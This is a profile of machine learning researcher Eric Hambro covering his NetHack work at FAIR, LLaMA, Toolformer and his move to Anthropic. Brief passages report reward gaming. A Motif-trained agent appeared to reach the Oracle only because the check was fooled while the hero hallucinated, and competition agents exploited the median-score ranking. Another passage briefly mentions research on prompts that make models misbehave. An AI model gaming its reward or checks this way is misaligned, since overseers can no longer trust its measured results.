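# Eric Hambro: from NetHack research at Meta to Anthropic

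## Career and collaborators

Eric Hambro is a machine learning researcher who worked from 2020 to 2023 at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory (formerly Facebook AI Research). He began there with programs that play the dungeon game NetHack. By 2023 most of his papers were about language models, the systems behind chatbots, and he had co-written the paper on Meta's LLaMA models. According to the only account that names his next employer, he then joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

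Hambro's career is of interest mainly for two moves, from game-playing programs to language models and from Meta to Anthropic. Many researchers who had trained game-playing programs applied their methods to language models in the same few years, and readers can follow that change through Hambro's successive papers. The change of employer matters because he wrote eleven papers at Meta, while bibliographies list none that he wrote for Anthropic.

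### Reinforcement learning, language models and fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing, such as points in a game. Its policy, written π(a | s), is the probability of taking action a in situation s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. This is hard because the reward may arrive long after the actions that earned it, and because the agent has to find good actions by chance before it can learn from them.

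A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It takes a passage as a string of tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It generates text by drawing one token, appending it to the passage and repeating. Developers first train the model on a very large body of general text, a stage called pretraining.

Fine-tuning is further training after that. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example answers and adjust the model to make them more probable by minimizing the sum of −log π(a | s) over the examples' tokens. In fine-tuning by RL, the model writes its own answers, and a reward determines which become more likely. When the reward comes from a second model trained to score answers as people would, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

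The same π appears in both settings because a language model can be treated as an agent. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024), which Hambro co-wrote, each token is an action, the text so far is the situation, and by default the model earns a reward of +1 if its final answer is correct. Someone who has trained agents for games already knows most of this vocabulary. Text is simpler than NetHack in one respect, since adding a given token to a given passage always has the same result, whereas chance decides much of what happens in the game.

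### From physics to Facebook AI

The fullest chronology is *Eric Hambro*, an undated profile on The Org, a website that publishes companies' organisation charts. Hambro took a BA and an MSci in experimental and theoretical physics at the University of Cambridge, and an MSc in machine learning at University College London (UCL). The profile does not date the degrees or his three jobs before Facebook, but it appears to list the most recent first. He was therefore probably a financial software developer at Bloomberg, then a senior machine learning consultant at Recognitive.AI, then a research engineer and senior machine learning engineer at PROWLER.io, a start-up. He was a research engineer at Facebook AI from September 2020 to November 2023, and his Anthropic entry begins in December 2023.

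*GPflux* (Dutordoir, Salimbeni and colleagues, 2021), the one publication from Hambro's time at PROWLER.io, presents a Python library for deep Gaussian processes, a subject unrelated to games or language. Hambro is third of its ten authors, and his listed affiliation is Secondmind, PROWLER.io's later name.

A Gaussian process is a method for estimating an unknown function from a limited number of measurements. Rather than one best-fitting curve it yields a probability distribution over curves, so every prediction comes with an error bar, typically narrow near the data and wide far away from it. Formally, the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, and a covariance function k(x, x′) fixes how closely the values at x and x′ go together. A deep Gaussian process stacks several of these, with the output of one layer serving as the input to the next:

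f(x) = f_L( … f_2( f_1(x) ) … )

The stack can represent functions that are smooth in one region and jagged in another, which a single process with a standard covariance function handles badly. However, the stacked model as a whole is no longer Gaussian, so the neat formulas for its predictions no longer apply and researchers have to use approximations.

*GPflux* attributes the difficulty of writing deep Gaussian process models to the mathematics of multivariate normal distributions and the bookkeeping of indices. It also reports no known open-source library that was actively maintained and that researchers could extend. When it announced the library, Secondmind contrasted this gap with the wealth of good software for ordinary deep neural networks. The library provides working versions of the leading algorithms and parts from which researchers can build new ones.

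The paper appeared on 12 April 2021, about seven months after Hambro started at Facebook. This put his name on a former employer's work well after he left, so the publication dates of his Meta papers may not show when he left Meta.

According to The Org, his work at Facebook focused on infrastructure and evaluation for training large language models, and on offline RL, in which an agent learns from recordings of past behaviour without playing new games. This work is as much engineering as science, because it involves building the software, datasets and tests that other people use in their experiments. His two first-author papers are work of this kind. One reports on a NetHack competition and the other introduces a NetHack dataset.

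### FAIR, UCL and the question of a doctorate

Much of the NetHack work was a collaboration between FAIR and the UCL DARK Lab (Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge), an RL group at UCL's Centre for Artificial Intelligence. Its members study agents in complex, open-ended worlds much like NetHack's, where an agent constantly receives new observations but no reliable reward, and may need outside knowledge to make progress.

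Joint appointments linked Facebook AI Research and UCL. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022) lists four people with both affiliations: Tim Rocktäschel, Edward Grefenstette, Minqi Jiang and Mikayel Samvelyan. The UCL DARK Lab's people page lists Rocktäschel as professor, Grefenstette as honorary professor, and Jiang and Samvelyan as former PhD students whose doctorates overlapped with the competition. Senior researchers therefore held posts at both institutions, and some of their students did doctoral research while working at the company.

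An engineer at FAIR could therefore work on papers with UCL students for years without belonging to UCL. Robert Kirk, a PhD student whose only listed affiliation in the competition report is UCL, shares four publications with Hambro. When ICLR accepted their joint study of RLHF for its 2024 conference, the lab announced it in its own news.

Hambro was probably not a UCL doctoral student himself, although all this could suggest that he was. The competition report lists him with only the Facebook symbol and a Facebook email address, while Jiang and Samvelyan, who were combining a doctorate with work at the company, have both the Facebook and UCL symbols. As a lead organiser and first author, he was well placed to correct a missing affiliation. He is also not among the five past and several current PhD students named on the lab's people page.

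The lab's people page alone cannot show whether Hambro took a doctorate at UCL, because it would not list one from another group. He is also missing from its list of former master's students, although he has a UCL master's, so he presumably took that degree under someone else or before the lab began keeping such a list. But The Org lists his education back to his BA and includes no doctorate, and no public source names a thesis or a supervisor. His master's degree and his UCL colleagues account for everything known of his connection with the university.

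### Raileanu, Samvelyan and the shared papers

The computer science bibliography dblp lists twelve distinct works by Eric Hambro from 2021 to 2024, counting preprint and conference versions of the same paper as one. Roberta Raileanu co-wrote eight of them and Samvelyan three.

| First posted | Work | Subject | Raileanu | Samvelyan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPflux | Library for deep Gaussian processes | | |
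| 2021 | MiniHack the Planet | Small test worlds for RL agents | | ✓ |
| 2022 | Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge | Competition between NetHack programs | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2022 | Dungeons and Data | Recorded NetHack games | ✓ | |
| 2023 | LLaMA | Language models | | |
| 2023 | Toolformer | Language models that use tools | ✓ | |
| 2023 | Understanding the Effects of RLHF | Effects of fine-tuning methods | ✓ | |
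| 2023 | Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks | Learning new tasks from examples | ✓ | |
| 2024 | GLoRe | Correcting a model's reasoning | ✓ | |
| 2024 | Rainbow Teaming | Prompts that expose a model's weaknesses | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2024 | Teaching Large Language Models to Reason | RL for mathematical reasoning | ✓ | |
| 2024 | Know When To Stop | Drift in generated text | | |

Raileanu completed a doctorate in deep RL at New York University in 2021 under Rob Fergus. In 2020 she co-wrote the paper that introduced the NetHack Learning Environment, the software that Hambro's NetHack work is built on. Her homepage, which is undated but includes papers from as late as 2025, lists her as a research scientist at Meta in London and an honorary lecturer at UCL who advises PhD students in the DARK lab. She started and led the team that taught Llama 3 to use tools such as a search engine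 and a Python interpreter. Her interests moved from games to language models over the same years as Hambro's. On five of their eight joint papers, all posted in 2023 or 2024, her name comes last, the position that machine learning researchers usually give to the senior member of a project. There is no record of whether she managed him at Meta, but she is his most regular co-author.

Samvelyan was earlier in his career. He did his doctorate at UCL from 2020 to 2024, then became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. He was first author of MiniHack, the earliest of Hambro's papers from Facebook, and of Rainbow Teaming (2024), which describes a method for generating many different prompts that make a language model misbehave. Between those two papers, he was one of many co-authors of the report on the competition that Hambro helped lead as an organiser.

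### The move to Anthropic

There is good evidence that Hambro left Meta. In a paper dated 8 March 2024, Havrilla and colleagues added the footnote "Work done while at Meta" to his name. Authors add such a note when a colleague has since moved elsewhere. The paper's date is also consistent with The Org, which lists his departure as November 2023. The footnote does not mention a new employer.

*GLoRe* (Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) listed Hambro under "FAIR at Meta" without a footnote in its version of 26 June 2024, but this is weak evidence that he was still on the staff. The paper had first appeared in February, and researchers commonly sign with the institution where they did the work. There had also been a seven-month delay with *GPflux*.

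The only source for Hambro's move to Anthropic is The Org, a third-party site that lists him as a member of technical staff there since December 2023, "specializing in large language model research". The site does not place him in Anthropic's organisation chart or at any of its offices. The entry is probably right, because it gives months and degrees as a CV would, leaves no gap after Facebook, and its account of his time at Meta agrees with his papers. The move is also ordinary for this circle, as Akbir Khan, another former PhD student of the DARK lab, went to Anthropic too. No confirmation from Anthropic has come to light, nor has a paper that Hambro signed as an employee.

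It is harder to judge whether Hambro is still at Anthropic. An undated profile cannot establish this, and the publication lists on dblp, last updated in February 2025, and in ML Anthology's *Hambro, Eric*, a separate index of machine learning papers, both stop at 2024. The most recent description of him is LLMpeople's *Eric Hambro*, an entry in an online directory of AI researchers, last reviewed on 12 March 2026. Its editors call him a "machine learning researcher and entrepreneur" and list Meta AI as his only organisation, leaving out Anthropic. They cite his personal homepage and the LLaMA paper. "Entrepreneur" could mean that he has since started a company, or it could refer to something much earlier; nothing else in the public record mentions a venture.

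The LLMpeople directory is weak evidence, because it also credits him with a report he did not write. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) introduced a language model for programming that learns from records of what code does when it runs. It was published in September 2025, nearly two years after Hambro's listed departure from Meta, and he is not among its some fifty authors or in its acknowledgements. The report does name three of his former co-authors: Vegard Mella and Naila Murray from the NetHack papers, and Aram Markosyan from Rainbow Teaming. That overlap may have led to the mistake, though LLMpeople gives no reason for the credit, and its stated policy is to treat contributions as "untrusted leads".

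Almost nothing is public about Hambro's work at Anthropic. The description "large language model research" would fit most of the company's technical staff, and no source names his team, a model he helped to train or a project he led. He also has not published an essay, talk or interview on AI safety that would show why he joined.

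## NetHack as a test for game-playing agents

NetHack is a single-player computer game from 1987 in which a hero explores a dungeon of more than 50 levels. To win, the player has to fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, carry it back up, get through five extremely hard final levels and offer it to the hero's god. Players call this "ascending". The screen is a grid of letters and symbols, and nothing moves until the player presses a key.

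NetHack generates a new dungeon at random for each game, and death is permanent, so a player who dies starts again in an unfamiliar dungeon. An agent therefore cannot win by memorising a sequence of moves, which is how the best method of the time beat Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game famous for being hard to explore. According to *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020), successful expert games last tens of thousands of turns, and the average successful game lasts hundreds of thousands. If winning were the only reward, an untrained agent would almost never receive it.

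The player also has to know a great deal. To get past Medusa, for example, the hero has to cross water, which rusts metal armour and ruins scrolls. A kraken in the water can also drown the hero. Greasing the armour stops the kraken from getting a grip, but a cursed can of grease makes the hero drop the weapon. Medusa's gaze kills, so the hero should wear a towel as a blindfold or turn a mirror on her. NetHack has about 450 kinds of item and 580 kinds of monster, and although most people learn how they interact from a wiki, a first win often takes years.

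### The research software

The NetHack Learning Environment (NLE) connects the game to the standard software interface for RL. At each step the agent receives the map, the hero's statistics, the inventory and the latest message, and it returns one of 93 actions. Researchers can also set the seed, the number from which the game generates its random dungeon, to test an agent on dungeons it did not encounter in training. An earlier interface, gym_nethack, removed traps, boulders and locked doors, but NLE left the rules unchanged. It also runs fast enough for laboratories with modest budgets. Hambro is not an author of the NLE paper, but Küttler and his co-authors thanked him for feedback.

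The first agents trained for a billion steps on smaller goals, such as finding the stairs down, eating or collecting gold. They found the stairs in 50 to 80 per cent of games, depending on the character, and learned to kick in locked doors on the way. When the goal was the game's score, they averaged 748 points as a monk and 11 as a tourist. None found the Oracle, a character a few levels down, except in one lucky game.

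Küttler and colleagues also defined solving NLE as winning ten games in a row, without retries, on unseen seeds and with randomly assigned characters. They thought this was out of reach for machine learning "in the foreseeable future" and recommended comparing agents by score in the meantime.

### Testing one skill at a time

When an agent dies on the third level of the full game, it is hard to tell whether it explored badly, forgot something or never learned to use its weapon. Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *MiniHack the Planet* with a kit for building small levels from NetHack's own parts. Hambro is sixth of the ten authors.

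NetHack's developers describe each level in a short text file, which can fix every detail or leave some to chance, such as which monster appears and where. MiniHack lets researchers write these files themselves or generate them with a few lines of Python, and then choose which events earn a reward. One example level is a labyrinth with an apple at the centre, a sleeping minotaur beside it and a wand of death somewhere in the passages. To succeed, the agent has to find the wand, zap it at the minotaur and eat the apple. Removing the minotaur makes the level a test of navigation alone.

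The kit came with 44 navigation tasks and a set of skill tasks. The skill tasks are harder to explore because they allow 75 actions, many of which need follow-up keystrokes. To put on a ring, for example, the agent has to give the command, pick the ring and choose a hand.

Because the tasks come in versions of increasing difficulty, they show where a method fails. All the standard agents learned to find a key and open a door in a small room, but none did in a larger one. In a two-room level, locked doors, monsters or lava each slowed learning, and all three together stopped it. The agents could also learn to zap a wand of death at a monster, but made no progress once the task required a longer chain of steps, as the full game constantly does. MiniHack has stayed in use, including in Hambro's later work on in-context learning.

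### Rules against learning in the 2021 competition

The NetHack Challenge at NeurIPS 2021, a major machine learning conference, returned to the full game. Hambro led its organisation with Sharada Mohanty of AIcrowd, the platform that ran it. It drew 483 entrants and 631 submissions over 144 days. Four tracks offered a total of $20,000 in prizes: best agent overall, best agent using a neural network, best agent without one, and best agent from an academic laboratory or independent researchers. Agents could use the whole keyboard but could not choose their character.

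The organisers ranked entries by number of wins, then median score, then mean score. No entry won a game, so the median score decided the result. In the final phase, each submission played 4,096 games.

Hambro and colleagues let the leading teams describe their own designs in the competition report. AutoAscend, by Maciej and Michał Sypetkowski, consists entirely of hand-written rules. One part of the program keeps track of the game, including levels the hero has left. The other chooses among "strategies" such as exploring a level. A more urgent strategy can interrupt a less urgent one, so combat interrupts exploration, and emergency healing interrupts combat. In a fight, the bot scores 34 options with a hand-written formula and takes the highest. The options are moving, striking, shooting and zapping a wand in each of eight directions, plus waiting and writing "Elbereth", a word that scares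 off many monsters. Under its rules for food, the bot eats safe, fresh corpses until full, falls back on rations when hungry, and prays when fainting, but at most once every 500 turns.

RAPH uses hand-written rules to choose whether the hero should eat, explore, manage the inventory or fight, and a neural network trained by RL controls only the fighting. During training, the software skipped everything between fights so that the network practised on one fight after another.

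KakaoBrain's team trained a neural network from scratch to play the whole game, but they gave it some help. Because the same key can mean different things in different situations, they split each decision into a type of action, a direction and an item. They also trained separate agents, with their own rewards, for five difficult roles such as the Tourist and the Healer. Each agent trained for 10 billion steps, ten times as many as the first NLE agents, on 224 processor cores and 16 graphics chips.

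Rule-based bots took the top three places overall. AutoAscend's median score was nearly three times that of RAPH, the winner of the neural track. Since RAPH was largely hand-written, this gap understates the lead of rules over pure learning. In the best single games, the lead was about fivefold. Even so, the neural entries improved nearly fivefold on the 2020 agents.

The organisers gave several reasons for the result. Programmers can write down a plan such as "find Minetown", but getting an agent to discover such plans by itself was an unsolved problem. Researchers had no established way to give a learning agent the information in the NetHack wiki. Learning agents also struggle to work out which of thousands of earlier actions led to a reward. Much of this is due to differences in prior knowledge. AutoAscend started with its programmers' understanding of the game, whereas KakaoBrain's agents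 had to learn to survive by trial and error.

### What the scores measured

AutoAscend won the competition with a median score of about 5,300 points. In a sample of 20,000 human games that ended in a win, the average score was 6.98 million, roughly 1,300 times as high. The lowest possible score for a win is 12,200, more than twice the bot's median. The bot's scores also depended heavily on the character it played. About one in 20 of its games as a Valkyrie, an easy role, scored above 30,000.

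The organisers criticised their own decision to rank agents by median. The median ignores how good the best games are, so teams gained most by improving their results with weak characters. Some agents stayed on the first levels, where the monsters are weak, and this probably contributed to how many starved, because food runs out there. Others stopped playing at a certain score to save evaluation time. RAPH's games show signs of both habits, neither of which brings an agent closer to the amulet. For future competitions, the organisers suggested a measure based on in-game achievements.

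A more specific goal can also go wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent trained with Motif, a method that turns a language model's assessments of progress in NetHack into rewards. The agent only appeared to reach the Oracle in an unprecedented 40 per cent of attempts. The software checked whether something that looked like the Oracle stood next to the hero, but the hero was hallucinating, a condition that makes monsters look like other creatures.

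### Learning from recorded games

The competition report also recommended learning from recordings of human play, such as those on the public server nethack.alt.org. Later in 2022, *Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) released those recordings in a form suitable for training, along with recordings of games played by AutoAscend.

| | Human games | AutoAscend games |
|---|---|---|
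| Games | 1,511,228 | 109,545 |
| Recorded steps | 9.86 billion | 3.48 billion |
| Players | 48,454 | 1 |
| Recorded at each step | Screen | Screen, keystroke, score |
| Median score | 836 | 5,422 |
| Mean score | 127,218 | 10,105 |
| Compressed size | 229 GB | 96.7 GB |

Most human games end early and badly, so AutoAscend's median score is well above the human median and places the bot in the top 7 per cent of players by that measure. The human mean, however, is far higher because of a minority of very long, successful games, including about 22,000 wins.

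However, the human recordings show what appeared on the screen but omit the player's keystrokes and the step-by-step changes in score, which most learning methods need. An agent therefore cannot directly imitate the keystrokes, and offline RL has no reward to learn from. The AutoAscend set includes both keystrokes and score changes, but it contains only one style of play and no expert games.

The team trained agents with a range of methods, using moolib, an RL library Hambro had co-written. Each agent played as random characters, and the scores below are averages over ten training runs.

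- RL in the game itself, with no recordings, reached 868 points.
- Behavioural cloning, which applies the objective of supervised fine-tuning to recorded keystrokes, reached 554 on the AutoAscend games.
- Three methods of offline RL did worse, and none averaged more than 160.
- RL and cloning together reached 1,282, the best result, though still only about an eighth of AutoAscend's own average.

The human games lacked recorded keystrokes, so the researchers trained a second network to infer them. It estimated p(a | s, s′), the probability that action a turned screen s into the next screen s′, and the researchers then cloned the inferred actions. But they had trained this network on games played by an agent that pressed keys at random and saw almost nothing beyond the opening. Cloning alone scored 5.4. Adding it to RL gave 884, no real improvement on the 868 from RL alone, although training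 was steadier.

The dataset therefore did only part of what the report called for. It made the recordings cheap to use, since the whole human set fits on a $30 drive, and it showed that a competent bot's games speed up learning. But the methods of 2022 could extract very little from the 22,000 human wins, even though those recordings contained everything an agent would need to see to finish the game.

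### Language models and the first win

Language models are trained on text about NetHack, which gives them much of the knowledge that earlier agents lacked, but at first this helped surprisingly little. In early results from BALROG, a benchmark that tests language models on games, the best model in the NetHack Learning Environment was OpenAI's o1-preview, with an average progression of 1.57 per cent.

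Progression replaces the in-game score. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as how often human players went on to win after getting as far as the agent did, judged by the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level it reached. Loitering on the first level earns almost nothing, which deals with one of the competition organisers' complaints. But a progression of 20 per cent does not mean that the agent has a one-in-five chance of winning, since it may play much worse from there than a person would.

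NetHack is difficult partly because an agent has to choose every keystroke. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models a library of 78 coded skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster, much like AutoAscend's strategies. Each skill uses the history of the game so far to pick keystrokes and to determine when to stop, for instance because the monster is dead or the hero is losing health. The language model only chooses which skill to use next. With skills, average progression rose from 0.69 to 1.98 per cent and the cost per game fell by 86 per cent. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, reached the fourth dungeon level in 84 per cent of games with skills, against 3 per cent with single keystrokes.

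In the same study, two small language models trained by RL gained 7.2 times as much dungeon depth when they used skills as when they used keystrokes. That fits the organisers' explanation of why rule-based agents had won in 2021. The comparison somewhat favours skills, though, because one skill covers many keystrokes, so the models play more of the game with the same number of decisions.

Memory also matters. Fox and colleagues let models write and run code to search a complete log of their own play. The best game on BALROG's public leaderboard, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had reached 20.6 per cent. With the log, the older GPT-5.6 reached 25.7 per cent in a single game, and 40.8 per cent when it could keep its log over five games. All five games used the same seed, so the agent could learn its way around one dungeon, which NLE's original test rules out.

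On 21 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on a public server on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this was the first recorded win by a language-model agent. Kenny had spent months building a harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its commands, and expected a win to depend on getting it exactly right. Astra instead wrote its own harness, with helper programs for tedious tasks and files for its notes. It could also consult the game's source code, a kind of outside knowledge that the 2021 organisers had suggested agents should use. The same model had scored at most 20.6 per cent on the leaderboard, where agents receive only the last 16 observations and no tools, so the harness probably made much of the difference.

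The winning hero was a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the easiest characters. In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) argue that all wins by bots and AI agents so far, including a few by hand-written bots on older versions, relied on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly roles. They work for Antithesis, a software-testing company, and report that its system finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80 per cent of seeds. This differs from winning as a player does, because a search can try many continuations of the same game and keep one that works, while NLE's rules forbid an agent to save and reload during a test.

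None of these results meets the 2020 definition of solving NLE. Astra has won once, with a favourable character. Even if Antithesis's system could play under the original rules at the same 80% success rate, it would win ten games in a row only about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

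## Language models that use tools and learn from examples

Hambro's last NetHack paper appeared in November 2022, and his first on language models followed three months later. Over the next 14 months he co-wrote papers on building language models, connecting them to tools and catching their factual errors, and one on games that used a method from language models. He is ninth of 14 authors on the earliest of these and second on the last two. He may have done a growing share of the work, but none of the papers describes what each author did.

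### LLaMA

The size of a language model is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that, for a fixed amount of computing, developers get the best results by training a smaller model on more text. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, extended this reasoning to include the cost of running the model. Developers train a model once but pay again every time someone uses it, so it can make sense to keep training a small model even when training a larger one to the same level would cost less.

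DeepMind's rule was to train a model with 10 billion parameters on about 200 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Touvron and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion parameters was still improving after a trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 |
| 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 |
| 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 |
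| 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 |

The largest model stays close to the older ratio, so the new idea applies mainly to the smaller ones. The team used only publicly available text. Two thirds of it was filtered web pages from Common Crawl, and the rest was mostly other web text, code, Wikipedia, books and scientific papers.

The 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks of the time and could run on a single graphics chip. The 65-billion model was roughly level with the best models from Google and DeepMind. It fell behind them on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, scoring 63.4 per cent against 67.5 for DeepMind's Chinchilla and 69.3 for Google's PaLM. The team suspected the cause was too few books in the training data, which included 177 GB of books and papers, while its rivals had used up to 2 TB of books. The model was also unreliable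 on facts. It gave truthful answers to 57 per cent of questions written to draw out false ones, twice GPT-3's rate.

According to *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), Meta at first licensed the models for research only, but allowed commercial use of their successor, Llama 2. *A Two-Stage Architecture for NDA Analysis* (2026) describes the family as widely adopted by academics. Hambro is not among the five corresponding authors listed in the paper.

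### How Toolformer makes its own training examples

Language models of that period could write fluently but still get simple division wrong. Giving them a calculator was an obvious remedy, but a model has to learn when to use it and what to type. Earlier methods relied on many human-labelled examples, or worked only for one task with a known tool. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had the model produce the examples itself.

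In this method, a tool call is a short piece of text that names a tool and gives its input. Software runs the tool and inserts the result into the text, where the model can read it like any other words. The researchers started with ordinary web pages and GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and followed four steps.

1. **Propose.** They showed the model a few hand-written examples of calls to one tool, followed by a web text. At each position in the text, they computed the probability that the model would open a call there. By default they kept up to five positions where this exceeded 5 per cent, and had the model write up to five calls for each.
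2. **Run.** They ran every call and recorded the result.
3. **Filter.** They kept a call only if its result made the words that came next in the original text easier to predict.
4. **Fine-tune.** They put the surviving calls and results back into the texts and trained the model on them.

The filter uses the ordinary training loss of a language model, which is high when the model gave the actual next words a low probability. For a call at position i in a text x₁ … xₙ, the loss is

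L(z) = −Σⱼ₌ᵢⁿ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁ … xⱼ₋₁)

where z is extra text placed in front of the passage. The weights w fall from 1/3 for the first token after the call to 1/15 for the fifth, and are zero after that, so a call has to help almost immediately. The researchers then compared two quantities:

L⁺ = L(call with its result)

L⁻ = min{ L(no call), L(call without its result) }

They kept the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ. The threshold τ was 1.0 for most tools and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, which produced few usable calls. L⁻ uses a minimum because the wording of a question can reveal part of the answer. Without the minimum, a call could pass the filter because of a hint in the model's own question rather than the tool's result.

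In the example sentence "Pittsburgh is also known as the Steel City", a proposed call before "the" queries a question-answering tool for Pittsburgh's other name. The tool returns "Steel City". The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and each word counts as one token.

| Next word | Weight | No call | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
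| Steel | 4/15 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| City | 1/5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| **Loss** | | **1.56** | **1.35** | **0.21** |

Here L⁻ is 1.35, the smaller of the first two losses, and L⁺ is 0.21. The difference of 1.14 is above the threshold, so the filter keeps the call. A call asking which country Pittsburgh is in would return "United States", which would not make "Steel" more likely, so the filter would remove it.

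The filter's scores on the real data were sensible but rough. A lookup of the Nile's length, placed just before the text stated that length, scored 2.08. In a text that gave 85 patients as 23% of a group, the model proposed dividing 85 by 23, which scored −0.02. But a search for "Fast train success", prompted by an advertising slogan, scored 0.92 even though it returned an irrelevant passage about a pop single. A helpful calendar lookup before the words "Easter Egg Hunt" scored only 0.33. Schick and colleagues thought some useless calls might even help by teaching the model not to rely on every result.

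| Tool | What it returns | Texts left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | A short answer from a second language model | 18,526 |
| Wikipedia search | Short passages that match a search term | 60,974 |
| Calculator | The result of basic arithmetic, to two decimals | 3,680 |
| Calendar | Today's date | 20,587 |
| Translation | An English version of a phrase | 3,156 |

### What the tools added

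After fine-tuning, the model wrote tool calls while answering questions. At each call, the software paused the model, ran the tool, inserted the result and let the model continue. The scores below are the percentages of questions the model answered correctly with no examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts (T-REx) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
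| Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Questions about dates (Dateset) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| General questions (TriviaQA) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

On facts and arithmetic, a small model with tools beat one about 25 times its size. Its arithmetic score nearly doubled even with the tools switched off, perhaps because the training texts contained so many worked calculations. On general questions, the researchers disabled the question-answering tool because it would have made the test trivial, and the model scored below GPT-3 with the simple search engine that remained. Translation results were mixed because the extra training on web text had weakened the model in some languages. The fine-tuning did not otherwise harm its ability to predict ordinary text. In a separate test with smaller models, tools helped only at about 775 million parameters and above.

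The researchers made the model use tools more often than it normally would, although the paper presents it as deciding for itself when to use one. Their software started a tool call whenever the marker that opens one was among the ten most likely next tokens. Under the normal rule, which takes only the single most likely token, the model called a tool for 40.3 per cent of the T-REx items and 8.5 per cent of the questions in another test, Web Questions. With the looser rule, these figures rose to 98.1 and 100 per cent. Under the normal rule, the model tended to call tools on items it would otherwise have got wrong, but this tendency disappeared under the looser one.

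Schick and colleagues listed several limits:

- The model could not feed one tool's output into another, because the calls in its training texts were independent of each other. The tests also allowed only one call per question.
- It could not refine a search or browse through the results.
- Small changes in the wording of a question could change whether it called a tool.
- The method wasted a lot of text. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.
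- It ignored what a call costs to run.

The first version of the paper, from February 2023, has eight authors, and Hambro is not among them. He is sixth of nine on the version that Schick and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year. That version adds an experiment with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which was already good enough that weaker tools such as the Wikipedia search no longer helped. Hambro had co-written the LLaMA paper and joined this one between the two versions, so he may well have worked on the experiment, but the paper does not credit it to anyone.

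Developers now often train models to use tools by reinforcement learning. The model works through a whole task, calling tools and reading their results, and the reward depends on the outcome. This suits chains of calls, which Toolformer's filter could not produce, because a search that only helps several steps later can still be rewarded. A recent example listed on Meta's research site, *Learning to Program Retrievals* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, October 2026), uses reinforcement learning to combine basic search operations.

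### Learning a new game from a few demonstrations

In Toolformer's first step, GPT-J learned the format of a tool call in context, from a few examples in its input and with no change to its parameters. In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning* (2023), Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues studied whether an agent could learn a new game the same way. Hambro is the second of five authors, and the paper lists Mikael Henaff and Roberta Raileanu as joint advisors.

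Games are harder than text in this respect because mistakes accumulate. An agent that takes one wrong step may reach a situation that the demonstration never covered, and some wrong steps are fatal.

The researchers used a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and trained it to predict an expert's next action. This is behavioural cloning again, as in the NetHack dataset paper. The difference is in what the network receives as input. Earlier transformer agents trained on one game at a time, so they could look back only at the current game, where the same situation rarely comes up twice. Raparthy and colleagues joined several complete games of the same task into one long sequence:

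(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) from game 1, then (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) from game 2, and so on

When the network predicts actions in a later game, it can use the expert's play in the earlier ones. In a first test, the team trained both kinds of agent on six-room MiniHack levels, then gave each one demonstration of an unfamiliar task, a labyrinth. The agent trained on several games at a time scored 0.78 out of 1. The other scored −0.32, since agents lose points for bumping into walls.

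Joining games together helps only if the earlier ones are useful for predicting the later one. The team therefore controlled what it called trajectory burstiness, the probability that a training sequence contains at least two games from the same level (the same randomly generated layout). At a burstiness of 1, every sequence includes such a pair, and the network can lower its loss by using one game to predict the other. At lower values, it must rely more often on information stored in its parameters. Results with one demonstration improved as burstiness rose, and the team set it to 1 in the main experiments.

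Randomness in the training games also helped. The researchers used "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action whatever the agent chooses. Two games on the same level then differ slightly, so the network cannot succeed by copying moves in order. Agents trained this way did better on the new task even when it had no randomness. More data, larger networks and a wider range of training tasks helped up to a point, but the gains levelled off at about 30,000 levels, 30 million parameters and eight tasks. Including the rewards in the sequences made almost no difference, probably because every game came from an expert.

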